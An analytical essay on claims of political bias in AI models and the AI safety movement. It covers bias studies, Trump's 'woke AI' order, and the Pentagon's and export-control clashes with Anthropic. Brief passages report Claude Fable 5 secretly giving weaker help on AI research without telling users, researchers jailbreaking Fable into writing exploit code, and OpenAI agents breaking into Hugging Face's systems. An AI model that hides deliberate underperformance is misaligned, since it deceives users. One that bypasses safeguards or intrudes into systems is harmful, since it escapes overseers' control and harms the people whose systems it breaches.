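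A test for political bias can mislead if it covers only one side's sensitivities. Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* recommends asking a chatbot, for a one-word answer, whether it would misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, if that were the only way to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Saying no is foolish, but the tester should also ask whether the chatbot would insult a Christian's faith to stop the same apocalypse. If it refuses that too, its problem is excessive politeness rather than a preference for the left.

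### What the tests of 2025 and 2026 found

*Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025), the largest test of users' perceptions, found that people see AI models as leaning left. About 10,000 Americans made more than 180,000 judgments of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, they saw nearly all of the models' answers as left-leaning. Democrats saw the slant as well as Republicans, so conservative sensitivity is unlikely to explain it. People rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the least. Musk's company, xAI, came second to OpenAI, although he had promised an unbiased chatbot. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant.

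That study measures how answers look to ordinary readers, whose opinions can be influenced. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the view that most academic economists hold. Before the conversation, some participants read that the chatbot had learned from sources skewed towards the party they opposed. In the strongest version, they also saw a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party (Trump or Pelosi).

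Without a warning, people's belief in the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by only 0.86, so the warning removed 28 per cent of ChatGPT's effect. The share of people who completely reversed their opinion dropped from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent. Participants who saw the warning also wrote more and argued more. The researchers made the same chatbot seem left-wing to Republicans and right-wing to Democrats, partly by using different photographs of the same man. A politician who repeats that AI is biased may therefore make people resist accurate corrections, even when the accusation is wrong.

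Both companies that conservatives criticise most have published their own tests. In *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI used about 500 questions covering 100 topics, with five phrasings per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI grader checked the answers for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, or refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's actual answers showed any sign of bias, though this depends heavily on what OpenAI counts as a sign. Strongly worded liberal questions made the models' answers less neutral than strongly worded conservative ones did, which fits the lean that people saw in the Stanford-led study by Westwood and colleagues.

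In *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic combined 150 topics with nine kinds of task to make 1,350 pairs of prompts. A Claude model then judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful.

| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Two Claude models (Anthropic) | 94–95% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 66% |

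Anthropic designed this test and one of its own models graded it, so a critic may suspect favouritism. But the company published the prompts and grading instructions, and its models scored below two competitors. A more serious weakness is that the score doesn't show which side the uneven pairs favour. If 94 per cent means that 6 per cent of the pairs, or 81, came out uneven, the score would be the same whether all of them favoured the left or about half favoured each side.

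In October 2025, David Sacks of the White House accused Anthropic of an agenda to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states, as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reported. Amodei replied that studies had not found Anthropic's models "uniquely politically biased". This is a modest defence, because a model can be biased without being uniquely so when nearly all models lean the same way.

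The evidence supports a weaker version of Vance's claim. People who judge the models' answers see a moderate lean to the left across most companies, including Musk's. The better models of 2025 usually argue for either side about equally well when asked. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the exact figures are out of date.

### Where the lean comes from

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and a political lean could enter at any of them. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Political Biases*, gave small language models extra training on partisan news and Reddit posts. The models' answers to a political quiz shifted towards the politics of the text, so training text can cause a lean.

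Musk blames the training text for the industry's bias, as DiGiuseppe and Robison note. But Rozado also gave his quizzes to base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, and they scored close to the centre on average. If the text fully explained the bias, base models should have leaned about as far left as the finished chatbots. The comparison isn't conclusive, because base models often answer incoherently, and a model that answers nearly at random will also score close to the centre.

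In the next stage, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Raters who mildly prefer answers that match their own opinions could unintentionally pass those opinions on to the chatbot. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of different groups of Americans. Base models' answers were closest to those of moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. After training on human ratings, models' answers moved closer to those of liberal, wealthy and highly educated people.

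The raters' politics may not fully explain this shift. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay and colleagues (2024) trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, using everyday and scientific facts with little political content. The models still gave higher scores to left-leaning statements, and the largest ones leaned furthest. The lean was strong on climate and trade unions but weak or even reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Perhaps left-leaning statements on some subjects resemble the style of factual writing, or the models learned the association from the text they were first trained on. A company could therefore hire equal numbers of Republican and Democratic raters and still produce a model that leans left.

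Written principles are a third possibility, and Dossier puts most of the blame on them. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a document it calls a constitution, which the model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. Dossier objects that nobody voted on the document and that a "progressive monoculture" wrote it. The version Anthropic published in 2023 drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, among other sources, and included principles on avoiding racist and sexist answers and respecting non-Western audiences. A conservative could fairly say that some of these choices reflect the tastes of liberal professionals. Later versions include an explicit instruction to be fair to people across the political spectrum.

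In an experiment called *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic tested whether it matters who writes a model's principles. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on them, and the company trained one model on the resulting constitution and another on its own. The first model showed less prejudice about social groups, but the two had similar political leanings when they answered opinion-poll questions. The two constitutions overlapped by about half, so this was only a partial test. Even so, it suggests that having ordinary Americans write Claude's constitution would do little to change its politics.

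The last and simplest way to change a model's politics is to tell it what to say. Most chatbots receive a hidden set of instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in 2025, which let reporters at The New York Times see what the company had changed. For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, Thompson and colleagues (2025) asked successive versions of the chatbot 41 political questions written by a polling organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

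Some of the changes followed complaints from Musk. In July, when Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk apologised for an "idiotic" answer and promised to fix it. The next day, Grok's answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his. One new instruction was not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and xAI withdrew it within days, after the chatbot praised Hitler. Molloy's phrase about getting caught is fair, because the instructions, Musk's complaints and the change in the answers are all public. Some answers moved left, however, so a few sentences of instruction don't give an owner complete control over a model's politics.

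Grok also scored 96 per cent on Anthropic's test, a few months after these changes. Anthropic tested whether Grok would help both sides equally well, while The Times tested what Grok would say when a user asked for its own answer. A model can do well on the first test and still give partisan answers on the second.

Deliberate instruction has the clearest evidence of the four causes, because reporters could compare Grok's answers before and after specific changes. But it can't explain a lean seen across companies with different owners and instructions. The most likely source of that lean is training after the first stage, including the human ratings, because finished chatbots show it clearly while base models don't. The results on truthfulness suggest that much of the lean is accidental.

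### Does safety work push models to the left?

A researcher could test whether work on catastrophic risk causes the lean by training one of two copies of a model to refuse help with pathogens and cyberattacks, then giving both copies the same paired prompts about taxes, abortion and immigration. If the copy with the extra training leaned further left, safety work would be partly responsible. None of the studies above did this. They tested the effects of partisan text, human ratings, truthfulness, written principles and instructions.

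Comparing companies is a rough substitute. Anthropic is the company most closely identified with preventing catastrophe, so its models should lean furthest left if that concern caused the slant. But users gave OpenAI's models the worst ratings, and Meta's did worst on Anthropic's own test. Both companies had opposed SB 1047, the safety advocates' bill. The companies differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't rule out a small effect, but it makes it unlikely that work on catastrophic risk is the main reason for the lean.

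Dossier suggests a less direct connection, in which people who want to halt AI development make everyone else's demands look moderate and so give "intellectual cover" to those who want to control what chatbots say. The article concedes that some people in the field sincerely fear an uncontrollable AI. Its argument is about political tactics, and it gives no example of a safety advocate asking a company to restrict conservative opinions. Sacks's version has a similar gap, because SB 53, the California law behind his complaint, does not regulate what a chatbot says about politics.

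Still, safety researchers have some responsibility for the training methods. Amodei was among the researchers who developed training from human preferences in 2017, partly to make AI systems do what people want, and Anthropic later introduced the constitution. Companies now use such methods to discourage many kinds of "harmful" answer, and they can put instructions for building a weapon in the same category as an insult to a minority group. A company that calls both a safety issue invites the suspicion that it is using one as an excuse for the other. It could reduce that suspicion by reporting its refusals on weapons and on politics separately.

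Anthropic has also given critics a reason to worry about hidden changes. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the model's documentation that some safeguards would "not be visible to the user", as Pearl reports. The model would still help with certain work on building AI, but less effectively, and would not tell the user it was holding back. After AI researchers reacted furiously, the company apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". The episode shows that an AI company can quietly make its model's answers worse on subjects it chooses, and that Anthropic was once willing to do so. It is not evidence of a political lean, because the safeguards concerned AI research.

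### The federal order on "woke AI"

Trump acted on the complaint about biased models before Vance's speech. On 23 July 2025 he signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two conditions for the language models federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers to deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not restrict what companies sell to private customers, and it allows exceptions for national security systems.

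In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply these conditions. Agencies must write them into contracts and obtain basic documents from the seller, including its acceptable use policy, a description of the model and a way for users to report bad answers. They may also ask how the company trained the model, what its system prompt contains and how it scored on bias tests. If a company breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the company for removing the model.

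Compliance therefore depends mostly on paperwork. The rules don't require a particular test or passing score, and under the order, officials should avoid demanding sensitive technical details where they can. This flexibility means companies don't have to pass a crude quiz, but it also gives officials a lot of discretion, so two agencies could look at the same score of 89 per cent and reach opposite decisions.

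The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the policy a "civil liberties nightmare" in 2025. It argued that the government was using its buying power to make companies adopt the administration's views, and that companies might abandon useful work on reducing discrimination to keep their contracts. The order's text gives this objection some support. Its only named example of an ideological dogma is "DEI", short for diversity, equity and inclusion, and it lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts that distort AI. Whether systemic racism exists, and how much it explains, is among the questions Americans disagree about most, so a model that treats the concept as a mere distortion is not neutral.

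Supporters can reply that a government may choose what it buys, and that an agency has good reason to reject a model that falsifies history. The order cites real failures, including the images of America's founders that Google's software produced. But if a Democratic president banned federal purchases of models that favour "ideological dogmas such as Christian nationalism", most Republicans would suspect that officials meant to punish conservative answers, even if the rest of the order required neutrality. The drafters could have avoided this problem by requiring equal treatment of opposing requests without naming any ideology.

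The order also fits poorly with research on why models lean. It bans partisan judgments that developers add intentionally, so a lean that comes by accident from training text or human ratings may not break the neutrality rule. xAI wrote Grok's July 2025 instructions intentionally, but it had published them, so it could argue that users were able to see the judgments behind the answers.

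## Do the accusers have a political bias of their own?

Trump's order on "woke AI" lets officials influence the politics of the AI they buy. Safety advocates and their allies think this kind of power is a bigger problem than any bias of their own. They say AI investors and Trump's circle are running an organised campaign against them, and that the government has punished Anthropic because it considers the company liberal. Critics on the left also think AI companies are manipulating the debate, but by warning about extinction.

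### An organised campaign

The most detailed case that there was a campaign is Tyler Johnston's analysis, published in the newsletter Model Republic on 25 September 2026, two and a half weeks after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Johnston runs the Midas Project, which campaigns on the conduct of AI companies. OpenAI subpoenaed the group in 2025. Johnston opposes the people he studied, much as Sacks opposes Anthropic.

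In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. These included the claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Another was criticism of METR, the nonprofit that tests AI agents. He then tracked how often the accounts used each line of attack.

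Versions of these arguments had long circulated, but each suddenly became more common right after Coxon's resignation. Many of the accounts that pushed them had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, or political groups such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. Johnston concludes that the accusation of running an influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He also admits that some of the heaviest posters have no known industry ties, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few, such as Jim Stewartson, are on the left and dismiss the warnings as industry hype.

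The timing is weak evidence of coordination. Coxon's posts had 173 million views by the time Johnston wrote, so anyone with an opinion about AI safety had a reason to post that week. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance that someone coordinated the backlash at 30 per cent, and that a jump in hostile posts was 95 per cent likely with a campaign and 90 per cent likely without one. By Bayes' rule, the jump should raise the reader's estimate only to about 31 per cent. Johnston himself mentions an ordinary explanation for the attacks on METR, which is that Amodei had just held it up as a model evaluator in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

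Johnston looked for accounts that were attacking safety advocates, so his sample also can't show how most people on X reacted. A high volume of posts from industry-linked accounts doesn't show whether they started the backlash or joined it. If they wrote 4,000 of the 10,000 posts, the other critics might have copied them or reached the same opinions after reading the same news. An investigator could learn more by checking who used each argument first, and whether supposedly unconnected accounts posted the same unusual wording within minutes of each other. Running the same count on the safety advocates' supporters would also help, since their posts probably jumped that week too. Evidence of payments, shared drafts or instructions would settle whether the accounts were coordinated.

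A month later, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) made nearly the same accusation against the other side, with the same weakness. Wang and Johnston both found real connections between people who agree with each other, but neither found anyone giving orders. The claim that a public relations firm booked Coxon's interviews is more specific than anything in Johnston's analysis, but it rests on unnamed sources.

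There is better evidence of organisation inside Trump's circle. Johnston notes that the White House reposted a Pentagon account's declaration that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". That fits with the memo on effective altruism circulating in the White House the same month. Sources told Curi and Caputo (*Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, 2026) that Trump's surrogates see Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. If that is right, some of the attacks are deliberate political messaging before an election, and Trump's surrogates chose Amodei as a target partly because of his politics. It doesn't follow that AI companies directed the attacks.

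The industry was also too divided to run a single campaign. Musk, who owns an AI company, first called Coxon's resignation a "psy op". He then changed his mind, more or less accepted a one-in-ten chance that AI will cause human extinction, and endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future received no new donations in the quarter that included the September backlash. It still had money from earlier gifts, so the network could still have played a role, but its donors evidently did not rush to fund a new campaign through it.

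Leading the Future exists to campaign against AI regulation. Johnston has good reason to say that many of the loudest accusers have a financial or political stake in the outcome.

### The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic

The government can do much more to a company than post about it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, describes how the Pentagon turned against Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms governing the Pentagon's use always ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human approval. These limits did not trouble officials at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth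 up to $200 million.

That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and Anthropic believed that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for companies that could expose military systems to infiltration or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

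At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump posted that the country would never let "a radical left, woke company" dictate how its military fights. He called Anthropic's people "Leftwing nut jobs" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including non-military business.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. Daring Fireball's *U.S. Judge Blocks Trump Defense Department's Anthropic Blacklisting* (2026) quotes a news report that identifies the judge, Lin, as a Biden appointee. Republican presidents appointed all three judges on the Washington panel, according to *Trump-appointed judges refuse to block Trump blacklisting of Anthropic AI tech*.

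| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco (Lin) | Temporarily blocks the first designation |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Refuses to pause the second designation |
| 27 August | Federal district court, San Francisco (Lin) | Finds the first designation unlawful and blocks it permanently |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Upholds the second designation, 2–1 |

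In August, Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Officials had justified three actions against the company in a single four-page memo, which they wrote after taking two of them. They had first argued that Anthropic had a backdoor into its software once the military was using it. Anthropic has no such access, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The officials' remaining justification was that they had lost "trust" in Anthropic, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that they wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance".

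In the appeals court in Washington, however, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had enough evidence of a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) adds that the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces limits on its product is not the kind of risk for which the law allows blacklisting. Lin's ruling on the other designation stayed in effect.

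Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, who had both worked in his first administration, and a cynic could explain the result that way. But Henderson is also a Republican appointee, and Anthropic's supporters crossed party lines. The libertarian Cato Institute, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and the Electronic Frontier Foundation all signed the same *Brief of Amici Curiae* (FIRE, EFF and others, 2026). A free-market taxpayers' group called the government's action overreach in a separate brief (TPAF, 2026). Their support shows that people with little sympathy for the left found it alarming, but is weaker evidence of why the government acted.

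### Contract, security or politics?

The contract dispute was real. On 9 January Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services, so it could have made the same demand of a Republican-leaning company. An elected government also has good reason not to let a supplier decide how it may fight. But the dispute only explains why the Pentagon would stop buying from Anthropic, a step Amodei had offered to help with. It doesn't explain why every civilian agency had to stop too, or why a company that makes aircraft parts couldn't use Claude in its accounts department. Government lawyers seem to have seen this problem, because they later told Lin's court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to WileyConnect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

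The security argument is less convincing. If Hegseth thought Anthropic might sabotage its own software, he probably would not have threatened to force the company to supply it. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after the ban, telling Anthropic "we are very close here". The appeals court accepted a more modest version of the argument. A model that refuses some orders, or a supplier that might cut off service in a dispute, could fail soldiers during a war. That is a reason to keep Claude out of combat systems, but not to treat Anthropic like a foreign saboteur.

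The extra measures therefore look like punishment, but it is harder to tell what Trump and Hegseth were punishing. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that refusing contract terms is not speech, even when a company gives noble reasons for refusing. On that view, the government could have been responding only to the refusal. But the government complained in its memo about Anthropic's statements to the press, which makes Lin's explanation more plausible.

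Retaliating against a company for its criticism is different from retaliating against it for being liberal. A conservative company might have been treated the same way if its chief executive had criticised the Pentagon in *The New York Times*, as Amodei did. Separating the two motives would require comparing Anthropic with a company that had conservative leaders and publicly refused the same terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that his other suppliers had never raised its concerns, so there was no such company.

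The best evidence of partisan motive is Trump's post cutting off Anthropic, in which he also called the company "radical left" and "woke". He may only have been insulting a company he was already angry with, but mentioning its politics while announcing its punishment gives people good reason to think the two are connected.

### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

The evidence of political motive is much weaker in the second clash. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards, including filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Three days later, the government barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality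 in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to other models, and all of them could do it, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* called it an "oddity" that the government acted on abilities that were not cutting-edge.

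Officials had a reason to treat Fable differently, although restricting only Anthropic's models looks like singling it out, since other companies' models could do the same things. Anthropic itself says that Mythos, which shares Fable's underlying model, is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and nearly all human experts. Someone who learns of a small hole in the safeguards around such a model could reasonably worry about a larger one. The report came from Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and had no obvious interest in harming it.

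The way the episode ended also suggests that the government's concern was security. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had allowed a partial release of Mythos a few days earlier. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), he wrote about risks and "significant progress", as a technical reviewer would.

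There are some grounds for suspicion. Amodei had resisted the administration's requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government was also fighting Anthropic in court at the time. When the controls ended, the company promised officials earlier access to its models, as well as dedicated staff and computing power for testing. In a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop, Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, called this "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". His complaint is that officials make up rules as they go and bargain over them, which can hurt any company, whatever its politics.

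The episode casts more doubt on the administration's consistency. In June it treated a possible cyberattack tool as dangerous enough to shut off a product overnight. In August Sacks warned that safety advocates wanted a "DMV for AI" that would hold up new models, and in September Trump called the danger of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Someone can fear AI cyberattacks without believing that AI could destroy humanity, so these positions don't strictly contradict each other. But when Sacks gave his warning, the government had just made one company wait for permission, without any of the published rules that a licensing office would have.

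Anthropic's position was more consistent than it may look. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The letter the company received on 12 June took effect immediately and did not explain the specific concern. A company can reasonably support the government having this power and still object when the government uses it without explaining why, although such powers are easier to support before they are used against you.

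### The charge from the left

The Trump administration treats AI safety as a left-wing cause, but many people on the left think it serves big business. The progressive journalist Judd Legum raised this possibility in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (2026), ten days after Coxon's resignation. He called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was slowing down. He pointed out that American companies had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres while Chinese rivals released models with many of the same abilities at a fraction of the cost. He also quoted the venture capitalist Roger McNamee, who thinks Anthropic and OpenAI were in "panic mode" before their planned share sales and wanted the government to ban open-source competitors in the name of safety.

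This is Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture with a different culprit, and it needs the same kind of evidence. McNamee offered a motive but no bill, draft or lobbying record. None of the three steps in Amodei's September plan is a ban on open-source models. A slowdown that bound only the leading companies would help their rivals. If the leader is nine months ahead and works at half speed for a year while a rival continues at full speed, the lead shrinks to three months. McNamee's theory therefore depends on rules that also restrain the cheaper competitors. Amodei does want agreements with authoritarian governments, which could restrain Chinese companies, so any terms on open models in such agreements are worth watching.

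The companies' behaviour also fits the theory badly. Legum himself reports that Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale on 11 September because of "everything happening with safety". If the warnings were meant to help sell shares, they had the opposite effect in that case. Legum's complaint that Anthropic hadn't slowed down was fair when he wrote it, but Amodei announced a six-week delay in November, which partly addresses it.

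Academics had criticised the movement's ideology for years before this. The 2023 essay on Schneier on Security asked whether the public should listen to "wealthy futurists" who discount climate change because they are already thinking about colonies on Mars. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna host a podcast that treats most predictions about advanced AI as hype. Their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, mocks the idea that "piles of linear algebra" will become conscious if they grow large enough. It says talk of dangerous models draws attention away from the theft of creative work and the exploitation of the workers who clean up AI's output. In NYU's *AI snake oil is here, and it's a distraction*, the engineering professor Siddharth Garg says people should be discussing foreseeable short-term harms instead. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) goes further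 and says the "hyped-up threat" is meant to misdirect opposition and regulation.

The point about consciousness doesn't address what most safety advocates are worried about. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems did not need to be conscious to do it. The distraction argument is better, because politicians have limited time and newspapers have limited space. But officials were still acting on ordinary harms in the autumn of 2026, when they should have lost interest if talk of extinction crowded out everything else. Hashim and Irwin report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI that October over claims that ChatGPT harms children. Biden's 2023 order also dealt with discrimination at length alongside its rule on dangerous models. These two examples don't prove that there is no trade-off, but they make a large one less likely.

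In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers the left's accusation by citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. He adds that the company leaders who now give these warnings were giving them before they had companies to promote. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere and did not start as advertising. But Alexander overreaches when he calls every version of the corporate story "clearly false", because a company can sincerely fear something and still prefer the solution that suits it best. For example, a brewer who worries about drunk driving may still lobby for more police checks rather than higher taxes on beer.

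Anthropic's views have also hurt the company in ways a marketing department would have avoided. It put a $200 million agreement at risk over two restrictions and lost its federal customers for a time. In June, its own warnings about what models like Mythos could do in the wrong hands helped convince officials that Fable was dangerous. Standing up to Trump can win a company admirers, and some of Anthropic's customers may have liked it more afterwards, but nobody could have counted on that while Hegseth was threatening to cut it off from every defence contractor in the country.

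### Left-wing cause or corporate front?

People on the left disagree about how to treat warnings of existential risk from AI. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the threat with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, Bender and Hanna (2026) devoted an episode of their podcast to his "descent into doomerism". In Current Affairs' *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, the socialist journalist Garrison Lovely argues that the left should take the risks seriously because companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, Brian Merchant (2026), a longtime critic of big technology companies, is sure that AI won't exterminate anyone, but thinks the fear that it will may strengthen the movement against those companies.

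The strongest forms of the two accusations contradict each other, because AI safety can't be both the left's plan to cripple the AI industry and the industry's plan to protect its profits. People who believe the first have to explain why so many left-wing writers reject AI safety, and those who believe the second, why Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president spent so much money fighting it.

Milder versions of both accusations can be true, because they concern different kinds of bias. Anthropic's politically active employees give mostly to Democrats, which is affiliation bias. Some of the rules they support might also help Anthropic against its competitors, which would be policy bias. The same engineer could donate to Alex Bores, own shares in Anthropic, and sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone. Safety advocates could also lean towards the Democrats despite criticism from socialists,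 who often accuse the Democratic Party of serving big business too.

The left's accusation is strongest when it concerns access. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a friendly criticism, says that for years the movement worked behind closed doors with researchers, executives and policymakers, and left out the public "by design". People who spend years persuading executives may gradually stop proposing things that executives would never accept. We can check for this by looking at whether advocates support rules that the big companies dislike. They did in 2024, when they campaigned for SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed.

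## Did safety advocates accept one side's politics while it was ahead?

Safety advocates opposed the biggest AI companies over SB 1047, but some critics on the right doubt that they would ever oppose their political friends. On this view, advocates tolerated progressive politics while Democrats governed and liberal-minded companies led in AI. They began to complain about partisanship only after Trump and Musk gained ground. No critic seems to have set out the whole accusation in one place. It comes in two versions, and the tech right's opponents have a mirror image of it:

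- Advocates worked with the Biden administration, ignored its ideology, and objected to partisanship once they had lost their access. Sriram Krishnan and Dean Ball have both come close to saying this.
- Advocates said little about progressive slant at Google and OpenAI but objected loudly to Musk's company, xAI. Complaints about "woke AI" imply this, but nobody prominent appears to have argued it in full.
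- The tech right denounced government pressure on AI companies under Biden and accepts it under Trump. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, argued this twice in 2026.

### The October 2025 exchange

The accusation about government surfaced in October 2025, after Sacks replied to Jack Clark's essay by accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture. In *AI #138 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of the posts that followed. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the technology may kill everyone, so he was not neutral, but he quoted both sides.

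Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, wrote that nobody would publish an essay as strange as Clark's without believing it. He added that "a small handful of Thiel business associates and a16z/Scale AI executives" held every key AI position in the government while lecturing others about regulatory capture. (Peter Thiel is an investor who backed Vance's career, a16z is Andreessen Horowitz, and Scale AI prepares training data.) Some people replied that "EA shills" and lawyers had been in charge under Biden.

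Ó hÉigeartaigh's description mostly fits the White House. Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, had been chief of staff at Thiel Capital and a director at Scale AI, and Vance had worked for one of Thiel's funds (Fortune, 2024). Sacks had worked with Thiel at PayPal, and Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, counts 12 executives or venture capitalists with large AI investments among the 13 members of the president's science council. But "every key position" is an exaggeration. Howard Lutnick at the Commerce Department came from finance and Pete Hegseth at the Pentagon came from television, and both made important decisions about Anthropic in 2026.

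Krishnan's answer was longer and more polite than Sacks's. He said that safety organisations employed smart people, including friends of his, but that they lacked "epistemic humility on their biases", and that this tainted their technical work. He asked how many of their employees put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10 per cent, and why funders like Open Philanthropy paid for most forecasts of AI progress. He found it hard to trust policy work with an ideology behind it.

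In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Krishnan does not say that safety advocates had been content with Democratic ideology. But Mowshowitz thought Krishnan was gloating that they had "supposedly lost". Responding to the same suggestion, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that advocates were afraid AI would kill or disempower everyone, not upset about being out of power.

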